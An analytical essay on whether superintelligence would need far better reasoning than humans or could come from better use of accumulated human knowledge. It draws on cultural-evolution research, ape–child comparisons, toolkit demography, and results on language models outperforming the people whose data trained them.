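# Whether superintelligence needs far more than human intelligence or could come from better use of human knowledge

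## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that greatly outperforms humans across almost all cognitive tasks. Most people who expect such a system picture a machine that reasons far better than any person, immediately sees what the best scientists miss, and solves problems that no human team could solve, however long it worked. This is the raw-intelligence account. People who hold it accept that knowledge matters, but they think it is the easy part, because anyone can walk into a library. They think progress depends on the ability to work out something new from existing knowledge.

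Many of them also expect an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each gain in ability speeds up the next. The classic version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that a machine more intelligent than people can design something more intelligent than anything people can design, so if people designed the machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself. Good thought the machine would be the last invention anyone need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell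 us how to keep it under control", a condition that Vinge (1993) quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and Chalmers leaves out. In an earlier sketch, Good (1962) had people educate the machine, then teach it its own construction, and only then ask it for a better design, so learning from humans came before the explosion. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, calls a quick step from automated AI research to superintelligence "almost the default story of AI progress", then argues against it.

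The rival view, the knowledge-use account, starts from how badly people use what humanity already knows. A person can master one or two fields. Experts retire, and their successors start again from textbooks. A result that would help biologists may be published in a physics journal that no biologist reads. Suppose an AI system reasoned about as well as a capable scientist but had absorbed the whole written record, could run in thousands of copies, and could pass whatever one copy learned to all the others. Proponents of the knowledge-use account think such a system could be superintelligent without reasoning much better than people do. They can accept that better reasoners are possible, but they think superintelligence could arrive without them because there is already a culture overhang, a stock of human knowledge that has not been fully used and that a sufficiently able AI could exploit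 quickly.

### What counts as superintelligent

Some of the disagreement is about what "superintelligence" means. Bostrom (1997), a philosopher then at the London School of Economics, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The intellect could run on anything, including a number of interconnected computers. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguished speed, collective and quality forms. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter on these forms, summarizes each.

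A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A competent chemist who had a thousand years for every one of ours could, with the same mind, do a great deal of chemistry.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, none of which need be remarkable. It does best on work that can be split into parts, and adding members or organising them better improves it. On some tasks, adding people helps much less than making one person faster. The reading group's guide gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one person would.

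Quality superintelligence is the form closest to the popular picture. Following Bostrom, Pablo and Leo define it in the Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry *Quality superintelligence* as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". It could do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people do things that other animals cannot.

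Only the quality form requires better reasoning than ours. The speed form needs faster hardware, and the collective form needs copies and good organisation. Knowledge is not on the list, though a system that had read everything could also be fast or run as many copies. In an answer to Edge, an online magazine, Bostrom did note that each new copy of an AI could start with everything its predecessors knew. But he also thought that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter even more than processing power and memory, which puts him nearer to the raw-intelligence account.

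He also argued that the three forms differ in what they can do directly but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually build the others. A system that was superintelligent through speed and numbers alone could do AI research and produce a better reasoner. The two accounts might therefore describe successive stages, and evidence that better use of knowledge came first would not rule out superior reasoning later.

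People have long argued about how far better organisation could go by itself. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* held that the scientific community cannot absorb, or even notice, most of what it produces, and that solving its organisational problems would have results similar to a fast singularity. By this commenter's count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Another participant, who worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), suggested that the easy discoveries get made first. The first experiments on graphene were simple and won a Nobel prize. The participant had done one of the simple ones, and each experiment after it was far more complicated. If easy discoveries run out like this, a decline in output per scientist does not prove bad organisation, and better circulation of papers would help only so much. Neither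 commenter had data that could distinguish between the two explanations.

### How the choice of bar changes the answer

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the standard for superintelligence well above the best human brain. It uses "AGI", artificial general intelligence, for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. An "ASI", artificial superintelligence, must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and culture of 2010. It must also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. The definition specifies 2010 because better tools and textbooks make people more capable, which would keep raising the human standard. Without a fixed date, the humans could, in the extreme case, build a superintelligence first and have it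 do the task.

Under this definition, one ASI may consist of millions of instances running in parallel, which allows for the kind of system that the knowledge-use account describes. An example would be 10,000 copies of a system that reasons like a good human expert, has read everything and thinks ten times as fast as a person. Compared with any one specialist, it would do roughly as well in the specialist's own field, do better in every other field, and finish first.

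The first comparison with the DeepMind bar is the amount of labour. If "tens of thousands" means 20,000 experts, they do 200,000 working years of labour in a decade. A person works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year and the copies never stop, so the copies do about 440,000 working years of labour in one year. That would be enough if the problem splits into parts and the copies coordinate as well as the experts do. But Genewein and colleagues compare the system with the best result the human group could reach, whether through teamwork or through one outstanding member. When a problem depends on a single hard insight, one great expert may do better than 10,000 good ones, and the system would then need better reasoning.

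The 2010 date, however, could make the bar easier to clear. A system trained on current literature has access to about sixteen years of results that the experts lack, and it could outperform them on certain problems by recall alone. Even a clear win therefore wouldn't show how much the system relied on reasoning.

Other definitions nearly settle the question. Chalmers counts a system as superintelligent only if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and he does not count extra speed as extra intelligence. Wide reading alone seems unlikely to open a gap that large. Genewein and colleagues are more lenient. They allow that a system that only matches human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI, which makes the knowledge-use account much easier to accept. They also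 consider, but reject, a stricter test that requires the system to perform virtually the same with or without help from a large group of humans. A system that had absorbed every document in the world could still fail this test wherever people held useful tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people or organisations have but have not written down.

In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) can treat superintelligence as having already arrived because he sets a low bar for it. He reasons that computers already had superhuman memory and speed, and that language models added roughly human-level language, pattern recognition and conceptual analysis. Together, these abilities let AI read an entire scientific literature in minutes and be an expert in every complex subject at once, which no human can do. Smith concedes that AI is "jagged", still worse than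 people at some things. He thinks there is some chance that it never gets much better than people at judgement and intuition, although he would be surprised if it did not reach superhuman reasoning in mathematics.

Smith compares AI with a single person, and his claim is strong by that standard but weaker by the standard of "almost all cognitive tasks". He replies that human abilities are uneven too, since chimpanzees have better working memory than we do and nobody concludes that we lack general intelligence. The chimpanzee finding is disputed, because people who get the same practice may well outperform the animals, but his general point doesn't depend on it. Smith also argues that an AI could dominate the planet without being better than us at everything. That may be right, but a system could have that much power and still fall short of the usual definition of superintelligence.

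When Smith wrote, AI tools had recently helped to settle about 100 of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, mostly through a kind of improved literature search. Genewein and colleagues list more formidable results, including a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers on which much of computing depends. Such results make it much harder to doubt that AI is powerful, but they do not by themselves favour either account, since a system might reach them by reasoning better than mathematicians or by knowing more mathematics than any one of them.

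### Separating reasoning from knowledge

Testing the accounts requires a way to tell good reasoning from good use of what others have found. In 2019 the writer Matthew Barnett distinguished raw innovative ability, the capacity to figure things out from scratch, from culture processing, the ability to learn from, select among and build on what others have already worked out. He was following the economist Robin Hanson, who had suggested that cumulative culture sets humans apart from other animals. Cumulative culture is the knowledge, tools and practices that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. If Hanson is right, humans need not be the best raw innovators on Earth. Barnett pointed to evidence, including cases from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in which inherited know-how beat individual cleverness. He cared about this because of takeoff, the period in which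 AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He thought takeoff was less likely to be abrupt if culture explains human success.

Barnett recognized that testing for raw ability would be awkward. Most intelligence tests rely on language, which rules out other animals. Computers already beat people at some of what the tests measure, such as memory, without being better at inventing things.

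Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, thought the distinction itself was very hard to draw in a principled way, because culture so strongly influences our ability to make original discoveries. Someone who has learned algebra, or how to run a controlled experiment, is better at problems that nobody has solved before. Barnett had used the example of feral children, who grow up outside human society and seem unintelligent. Shah answered that they should be compared with feral animals, which also missed the chance to explore and to learn from their parents. He added that he would not put much trust in results from such a strange condition anyway.

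Another commenter on Barnett's essay said that part of the problem was the word "raw". It might mean how well someone solves a new problem alone, using skills they have already learned. Humans surely lead other animals in that sense, but much of their lead comes from culture. Or it might mean how well they would have done if they had never learned from a culture, and then one has to say what upbringing to imagine instead. A human raised by bears would be at a disadvantage to the bears, who evolved for that life, just as a bear raised by humans would be at a disadvantage to humans. The answer therefore depends on a somewhat arbitrary choice of upbringing.

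Neither sense works well for AI. A language model that had never learned from any human culture would be an untrained network and would solve nothing. If we include everything the model has learned, we credit its reasoning with knowledge it took from human writing.

Comparing systems is more useful than trying to strip the culture out of one. Raw intelligence is then the ability to solve new problems with knowledge, running speed and number of copies held fixed. If two systems match on those three, the one that solves more new problems has more raw intelligence. Chalmers already treats speed as separate from intelligence. Genewein and colleagues say that a fair comparison between a trained model and AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a perfect learner, would have to give AIXI the same training data. The number of copies has to be held fixed because a million ordinary mathematicians would prove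 more theorems than one without any of them being more intelligent.

With this definition, the dispute is largely about what would happen if human experts had everything an AI system has read, in a form they could use, along with the same working time and headcount. People who hold the raw-intelligence account expect that a superintelligence would still far outperform them, while people who hold the knowledge-use account expect most of its advantage to disappear.

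Nobody can run that experiment, and some of Shah's worry remains. Understanding what others teach takes some of the same abilities as discovering things, so two systems can read the same text and learn different amounts from it. Holding knowledge fixed leaves out this effect, and so may understate how much raw intelligence matters. The definition also counts methods of thought such as proof by contradiction and controlled experiment as knowledge, because people learn them from other people, even though they change how a person reasons about nearly everything. If a superintelligence owed its lead to better methods of thought, that would support the knowledge-use account if it found them in the human record, but would be evidence for greater raw intelligence if it devised them itself.

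## Whether humans succeeded through bigger brains or accumulated culture

Humans are the only species known to have gone from living like other animals to building telescopes and vaccines, so people on both sides of the argument about superintelligence cite human evolution. Our brains are roughly three times as large as those of the other great apes, which suggests that better reasoning made the difference. But we also have far more cumulative culture than any other species, and that may have mattered more. Our ancestors acquired both, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

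### Henrich's argument

Joseph Henrich, the Harvard anthropologist whose cases Barnett drew on, attributes human success mostly to culture. According to Clarke and Heyes (2016), in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, Henrich argues in his book *The Secret of Our Success* that people can live in so many habitats, and dominate most of the animals there, because of the tools and social arrangements that cumulative culture has produced, and much less because of individual cleverness.

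The argument starts with social learning. A child who grows up among foragers learns which plants are poisonous and how to make a bow by copying people who already know, rather than working it out from scratch. She pays most attention to those who seem skilful, successful or respected.

Because learners copy selectively, knowledge can accumulate. Some copies turn out better than the original, through luck or experiment, and the next learners copy those. Nobody has to understand why the improvement works. In one experiment, successive groups of people made a wheel run faster without learning the physics behind it. After enough rounds, a community has techniques that no member could have invented. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, point out that people seem to have invented the wheel only once, in Eurasia, although it is easy to copy and later generations reused it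 in mills and clocks. Some of this knowledge also improves thinking itself. A schoolchild who has learned fractions and decimals can solve problems that would have defeated the most intelligent people in the many societies that had no exact number words above three.

Other animals also accumulate a little culture. Homing pigeons improve their routes over successive generations, and *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduces this in simulated navigators without sophisticated communication or thought. So Henrich needs to explain why accumulation went so much further in humans.

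He sees a start-up problem. Large brains use a lot of energy and make birth dangerous. If a large brain is mainly good for learning from others, its benefits outweigh these drawbacks only when others know something worth learning. In a population where everyone knows only what they could have found out alone, someone who is good at copying gains almost nothing, so natural selection will not favour the large brain that would let culture build up.

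Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues simulated this problem in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018). When their simulated populations already relied on social learning, large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions once the fidelity of copying passed 0.85, where 1 is perfect. When the populations began with individuals who mostly learned alone, which is more plausible, fidelity had to be nearly perfect. These thresholds are probably too high, because the researchers deliberately biased the model against social learning. They also found that the process started more easily in species that already had more social learning, so an ape that copied its mother for some other reason would have had a head start.

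After that, genes and culture drive each other. As the stock of know-how grows, people who can learn and remember more of it do better. This favours bigger brains and longer childhoods, which allow the stock to grow again. Henrich and Muthukrishna think the 56 billion or so neurons our ancestors gained over about two million years were "for" learning from others and passing things on. Brains stopped growing perhaps 200,000 years ago, probably because of the difficulty of birth, but people could still use more knowledge by dividing it among specialists.

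Henrich therefore accepts that bigger brains mattered. He disagrees with the raw-intelligence account about what they were good for.

### Why accurate copying matters so much

A small improvement in learning from others could have had large effects. Suppose a skill passes from one person to one successor at a time, and each handover succeeds with probability p. On average, the first failure comes at handover number 1/(1 − p), which is the 10th if p is 0.90, the 20th if p is 0.95, and the 100th if p is 0.99. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 therefore doubles the average life of the skill, and so doubles the time in which somebody might improve it.

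Skills with many parts are more fragile. If making a bow takes ten steps and a learner gets each one right 99% of the time, the bow comes out right only about 90% of the time. Halving the error rate for each step, to 0.5%, raises this to about 95%, which again doubles the average life of the skill.

When teachers have more than one pupil, a small change in fidelity can determine whether a skill survives. Suppose each skilled person trains two apprentices. If each apprentice succeeds with probability 0.45, a skilled person leaves 0.9 skilled successors on average, and the skill is certain to die out eventually. If the probability is 0.55, the average is 1.1, and a skill that starts with one person has about a one-in-three chance of lasting indefinitely.

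Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, modelled a fuller version of this process, in which traits could be lost, invented from scratch, modified or combined in pairs to form new ones. In the model, small changes in fidelity could produce cumulative culture without any major change to the brain. Modification and combination mattered less, and novel invention hardly mattered. The chain calculation helps explain this, because a brilliant invention that disappears after ten handovers gives later generations nothing to build on.

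This helps Henrich, but perhaps less than it first seems. Fidelity depends partly on how well people think. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists some early changes that may have improved it, including joint attention (looking at the same thing as someone else and knowing it), theory of mind (working out what others know and want) and language. Later improvements were more purely cultural, such as breaking a task into simpler steps or teaching it explicitly. General reasoning can also help, since an apprentice who understands what each step in making a bow is for can work out a step he has forgotten. So the models explain how a small change could have had a huge effect, but that change could have been in social skills or in general intelligence.

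### Comparing apes with small children

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these two possibilities in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, children should do better on every kind of task. If humans are specialised for culture, children at some age should be no better than apes with physical objects but already much better at learning from others.

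The researchers tested 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans in African and Indonesian sanctuaries, and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years away from school. Each participant did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, such as following a hidden reward as it moved or choosing a tool that would work. The social tasks involved following someone's gaze, communicating with gestures, judging what someone was trying to do and copying the solution to a problem.

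| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Inferring a hidden reward from noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |

The children and the chimpanzees tied on physical tasks, but the children did about twice as well on social ones. The largest gap was in social learning, the ability Henrich's argument most depends on. If the children were just generally more intelligent, it would be hard to explain why the chimpanzees did better at using a stick and adding quantities.

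However, the children beat both kinds of ape on the three causal tasks that did not require handling a tool. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctively human ability might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That ability would be closer to raw intelligence. They suspect that it evolved for understanding people and was later applied to physical things, but their data do not establish the order. Humans also designed and ran all the tests, which might have put the apes at a disadvantage in the social ones, although the team found no sign of this in earlier studies that used the same tasks.

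The experiment also compared chimpanzees who were ten years old on average with children who still had most of their development ahead of them. It would not detect an advantage in general reasoning that appeared at six or at fifteen. Testing older children would not solve the problem, because they have had years of schooling, and nobody could tell how much of their lead came from it.

Herrmann and colleagues predict that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills. Shah was right to distrust cases of feral children as evidence for this. Their early lives are badly documented, and parents may have abandoned some of the children because of an existing disability. Both accounts also predict that such a child would do badly, since even a brain that evolved to reason well would need a normal childhood to develop.

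Apes who grow up around people are more informative. The apes in this study had lived in close contact with the humans who fed and cared for them, yet the chimpanzees copied the demonstrated solution only 10% of the time. Access to human culture is not enough without an inherited ability to learn from it, which chimpanzees largely lack.

### Population size and toolkits

Another way to test Henrich's argument is to compare human groups, whose members presumably have much the same natural ability. If humans succeeded mainly through accumulated culture, groups with less of it should have simpler technology.

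The famous case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Some of the difference arose because Tasmanians had lost some of the tools they once made. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had disappeared.

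Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, explained the losses with a model in which every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α. Copies also vary, by an amount β, so a few learners end up better than the person they copied. With N learners, the average level of skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

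where ln is the natural logarithm and 0.577 is a constant that comes from the shape of the distribution. The typical shortfall is the same in a group of any size, but a larger group is more likely to include someone whose copy is unusually good, and the next generation copies that person.

Setting the change to zero gives the smallest group that can maintain a skill. The group needs about 620 learners if α is seven times β, and about 1,670 if α is eight times β. Henrich estimated that Tasmania had roughly 800 people learning any given skill, so by these numbers Tasmanians would keep the easier skill and slowly lose the harder one. This fits what Henrich saw in the archaeological record, where stone tools improved a little while bone tools disappeared.

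Because N appears only as a logarithm, increasing the group's size helps less than improving accuracy. Making the group ten times larger has the same effect as reducing α by 2.3β, which for the harder skill is less than a third of α.

Some archaeologists have suggested that Tasmanians gave up certain tools because they were not worth making in a cold maritime climate. In response, Henrich pointed to Tierra del Fuego, which is further south and about as cold and windy. People there hunted seals as the Tasmanians did, but they also had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes. Their population was at least twice as large as Tasmania's, and they had continuing contact with bigger groups to the north.

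In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd (2010) looked for the same pattern across ten Pacific island groups. They counted the parts in each society's fishing and shellfish-gathering tools, so that a stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1 and a crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. They reported that islands with small populations had simpler tools. Earlier studies on continents had found no such relationship, but Kline and Boyd thought those studies did not properly test it because nobody knew how much contact the groups had with their neighbours.

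Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, disputed both the model and the evidence. They argued that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that if everyone did so, population size would make no difference. They also doubted the Tasmanian story, arguing that bone points, which were easy to make, are the only kind of artefact archaeologists can show Tasmanians stopped making. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which were harder to make. The fishing evidence is also uncertain. Henrich himself noted an argument that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of seals.

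Vaesen and colleagues then collected the eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one other explanation. Six found no effect of population size, and four of those six linked complex tools only to environmental risk, such as the danger that a food source would fail. One of the two positive results was Kline and Boyd's. The other came from Collard, a co-author of the critique. His team's *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* covers 40 farming and herding groups, among which population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the number of parts. But larger societies also have more specialists, who get more practice, and neither positive study ruled this out as the cause. Read (2012) had already argued in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* that the data from Tasmania and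 Oceania do not support Henrich's model.

In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues answered the criticism of the model well. Henrich had already shown that if people usually copy their parents and only sometimes copy the most skilled person, skills change more slowly but the group size needed to keep them stays the same. They replied to the negative studies that the theory concerns the number of people who share information, which a census does not measure when groups are in constant contact. This is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because its supporters can attribute almost any negative result to unmeasured contact. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues left the Tasmanian case to a separate paper.

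Laboratory experiments have not settled the matter either. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe one set in which people learned climbing knots or photo editing from the previous "generation" of participants. After ten generations, the worst performer among those with access to more teachers did better than the best among those with fewer. But in the 2019 experiment *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, paper plane designs improved only when each participant saw one earlier plane, not two or four. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a 2024 review, concludes that larger or partially connected groups make accumulation more likely, as do teaching and language.

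Population size probably matters in some conditions, but Tasmania is much weaker evidence for this than its fame suggests. This weakens Henrich's broader thesis less than one might expect, because Vaesen and colleagues do not deny that skills accumulate, and nobody in the dispute attributes the gap between the Tasmanian and mainland toolkits to differences in brains.

### The case for better brains

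The analysis of the paper-plane experiment suggested that participants who saw several planes may have copied less selectively because they had too much to hold in working memory. If so, how much a person gains from a rich culture depends partly on their own brain's capacity.

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual intelligence a much larger role than Henrich does. He thinks humans evolved to fill a "cognitive niche", in which they survive by reasoning about cause and effect and by cooperating. A hunter who understands how antelopes behave can invent a trap in an afternoon, while antelopes need many generations to evolve a defence. This account largely avoids Henrich's start-up problem, because a better reasoner benefits even if nobody nearby knows anything worth copying.

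Henrich and Muthukrishna treat Pinker as a leading believer in the "heroic brain", quoting his view that innovation happens because "some person knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity". This is a little unfair, since Pinker also thinks that language and cooperation evolved alongside intelligence and made know-how far more valuable. Henrich and Muthukrishna object that people often make the same discovery independently, as happened with calculus, the telephone and natural selection, which suggests that the ideas behind these discoveries were already circulating and needed someone to combine them. But independent discovery shows only that no single genius was indispensable. Newton and Leibniz, who both invented calculus, were extraordinarily able, and most of their contemporaries could have read the same books without inventing it.

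In 2024 the psychologists Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi defended a version of the general-intelligence view, arguing that humans differ from other animals mainly in how much information they can process and share among systems such as memory, attention and learning. A small increase in this capacity could make a large difference, because some problems are impossible below a certain level. Suppose you know that Ann is taller than Beth and that Beth is taller than Carol. Concluding that Ann is taller than Carol requires keeping both facts in mind at once, so someone who could hold only one at a time could not work this out, however long they tried.

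Greater capacity might even explain the children's lead in social learning, since following a demonstration means keeping track of a person, an object and a goal at once. But some physical tasks also demand a lot of memory, and chimpanzees did better than the children on one of them, tracking a reward while its container changed places (70% to 57%). If the children already had much more general capacity at that age, they should have done better than the chimpanzees on this task.

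Smith's claim that chimpanzees have better working memory than people would count against a general human advantage, but there is no good evidence for it. The claim comes largely from an experiment that Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa published in 2007. They flashed numerals on a screen for about a fifth of a second and then covered them. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu could touch the hidden numerals in order more accurately than university students could, but he had practised far more. People did as well as Ayumu when Alan Silberberg and David Kearns let them practise the task. In Herrmann's much simpler test of remembering where a reward was, chimpanzees scored 95% and toddlers 91%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

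### What started it and what came afterwards

All these comparisons are weakened by the fact that they measure humans and apes today, after culture has been shaping human genes for something like ten thousand generations. Throughout that time, children who were good at learning from adults would have had an advantage, whatever first made culture important. Humans' ability to learn from others may therefore be a result of culture and not its cause. Similarly, modern chihuahuas are much more docile than wolves because people bred docility into them, so the difference doesn't show that chihuahuas exist because some wolves were unusually docile.

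There is also reason to doubt that a new ability to pass on knowledge was the decisive change. Many animals already teach or imitate to some degree, and passing on what one has learned is so useful that the ability should have evolved long before humans appeared. Perhaps our ancestors could already pass on enough, and something else made it worthwhile to pass on more. Fire would have reduced the energy they needed for digestion, and symbolic language or better cooperation might also have raised the value of shared knowledge. But imitation in other animals is far weaker than speech, and the chimpanzees' score of 10% suggests there was plenty of room for improvement.

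Fossils have not settled whether brain growth or culture came first. Henrich and Muthukrishna think culture was already driving brain growth two million years ago. Herrmann and colleagues think the crucial social skills probably had not yet evolved in *Homo erectus* between one and two million years ago, since its brain grew in a pattern more like a chimpanzee's and its groups left few signs of distinct cultures. If Herrmann and colleagues are right, some of our ancestors' brain growth came before those skills, and something other than sophisticated culture must have favoured it. Anyone who reasons from human origins to the speed of AI takeoff has to choose between these accounts without much evidence.

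The evidence about more recent human history is much stronger. People living 200,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, and brains may have shrunk a little over the past 20,000 years, while people developed farming, writing, mathematics and medicine. Changes in how the brain is organised might have contributed early on, but the past few centuries are far too short for genetic change to explain much of their progress. Culture has also raised scores on reasoning tests. During the last century, scores in the wealthiest societies rose dramatically on Raven's Matrices, a test of abstract patterns designed to be free of cultural influence.

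Humans needed their inherited ability to succeed, since a chimpanzee cannot learn engineering however much contact it has with people. But most of what human societies have learned to do since that ability evolved came from accumulated culture, with little or no improvement in the brain. We don't know how much faster a species with better brains would have made the same discoveries, or what else it would have found, because everyone who has contributed to human culture has had roughly the same kind of brain.

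## How a model trained on human work can outperform the people it learned from

In the first stage of training a language model, developers show it an enormous amount of human writing and adjust it to give more probability to whatever word the writer used next. This is a form of imitation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of how to train such models, argues that imitation can at best make a model as good as the people it imitates.

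That limit applies most clearly to a model with a single, consistent teacher. A language model learns from millions of people, who make different mistakes and know different things. It can outperform any of them by averaging out their mistakes, by answering each question as the people who understand it would, or by combining knowledge that was spread among them.

### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any one adviser. With eleven advisers, the majority is right 92.2% of the time. The advisers haven't learned anything new, but voting improves accuracy because it discards mistakes that most of them didn't make.

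This depends heavily on the advisers' mistakes being independent. If they all go wrong on the same cases, the majority stays at 70% however many advisers there are. If whenever one of the three is wrong exactly one other is wrong too, the majority is right only 55% of the time, which is worse than a single adviser. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that a majority's error rate can exceed the average member's, but never by more than a factor of two.

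Most real cases lie somewhere between independence and complete agreement. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses advisers whose errors partly depend on a shared hidden factor. As the number of advisers grows, the majority's accuracy approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) / √ρ)

where a is each adviser's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine their errors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a is 0.7 and ρ is 0.5, the limit is about 77%. An unlimited crowd of these advisers does slightly worse than three independent ones.

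A model trained on many people's chess games gives each possible move roughly the probability that one of those people would play it, so its probabilities can be used to take something like a vote among them. If the model picks moves at random according to these probabilities, it blunders as often as they did. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model used this way cannot beat the best of the people it learned from on average, at least when each of them contributes equally to every kind of case.

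Lowering a setting called the sampling temperature avoids this. At temperature 1, the model uses the probabilities as they are. At 0.5, it squares each one and rescales them, so a move with a probability of 60%, against two alternatives at 20% each, is played 82% of the time. Close to zero, the model nearly always plays the most probable move. This works even with one teacher if the teacher's mistakes are random, because the right move will still be the most common one in the data.

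Zhang and colleagues tested this on human games from Lichess, a free chess site. They trained three small models, one only on games by players rated up to 1,000, one up to 1,300 and one up to 1,500. The training data presented each game as a string of text, without a board or the rules. They then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of strength.

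At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of around 1,500. That put the first model up to 500 points above the best player it had learned from, and a player with a 500-point lead can expect to score about 95% of the available points. At temperature 1 the advantage disappeared. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, probably those where an ordinary player might make a mistake that loses the game.

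The third model did not outperform the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues think this was because stronger players are less varied, and in common positions the moves in the 1,500 data set did vary less than those in the 1,000 set. Many players rated 1,000 may be like a 1,500 player who makes random slips, but players rated 1,500 fall short of 2,000 because of shared gaps in their understanding, not just random slips. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that a small network without access to the board position cannot play much better than 1,500, whatever games it is trained on. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not.

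Shared mistakes also limit the gain from polling several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong about a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that groups of models selected for diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks, although the differences were small, such as 3.2 wrong answers per 100 instead of 4.6.

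### Choosing the right expert and combining what experts know

A majority vote gives the wrong answer when most people share a misconception. A model that answered legal questions by averaging everyone's guesses would often repeat popular mistakes. But lawyers write much of the text about law, so a model that learns how people write about contracts is mostly learning from people who understand them.

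Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, worked out when this helps. For two experts a and b, a model can do better than both only if the average over the test questions of

(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)

is above zero, where r is how well an expert answers a question and g is the share of the training text on that question that comes from that expert. In other words, people need to write more about what they know than about what they don't.

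To test this, the researchers invented a web of facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could already know the answers. They divided the facts into 5,000 fields and created simulated experts, each of whom knew as little as 1% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. When there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about their own fields, a small language model trained on their writing came close to perfect accuracy. It did worse when they wrote more about other fields. Real people only partly keep to their own fields, since they write a lot about medicine and economics without knowing much about either.

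Averaging can produce the right answer even when most experts are wrong, if their wrong answers are scattered. In one version of the same fictional world, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts, and a model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. About 20 of the experts would give the true answer to any given question, while the other 80 would spread their answers over many false ones.

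Choosing the right expert largely explains how one system can be competent in law, chemistry and medicine at once, which no person can be. This strongly supports the knowledge-use account when the model is compared with an individual, but less so when it is compared with a large organisation, because somebody already knew the answer to every question the model gets right in this way. An organisation with the right specialists could have asked them, although this would have taken longer.

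A model can go further by combining what different people know. Suppose one expert knows that a composer was born in a certain town, and another knows which river runs through that town. Neither can identify the river that runs through the composer's birthplace, but a model that has learned from both might be able to. Combining ideas from separate scientific papers is a harder version of the same task.

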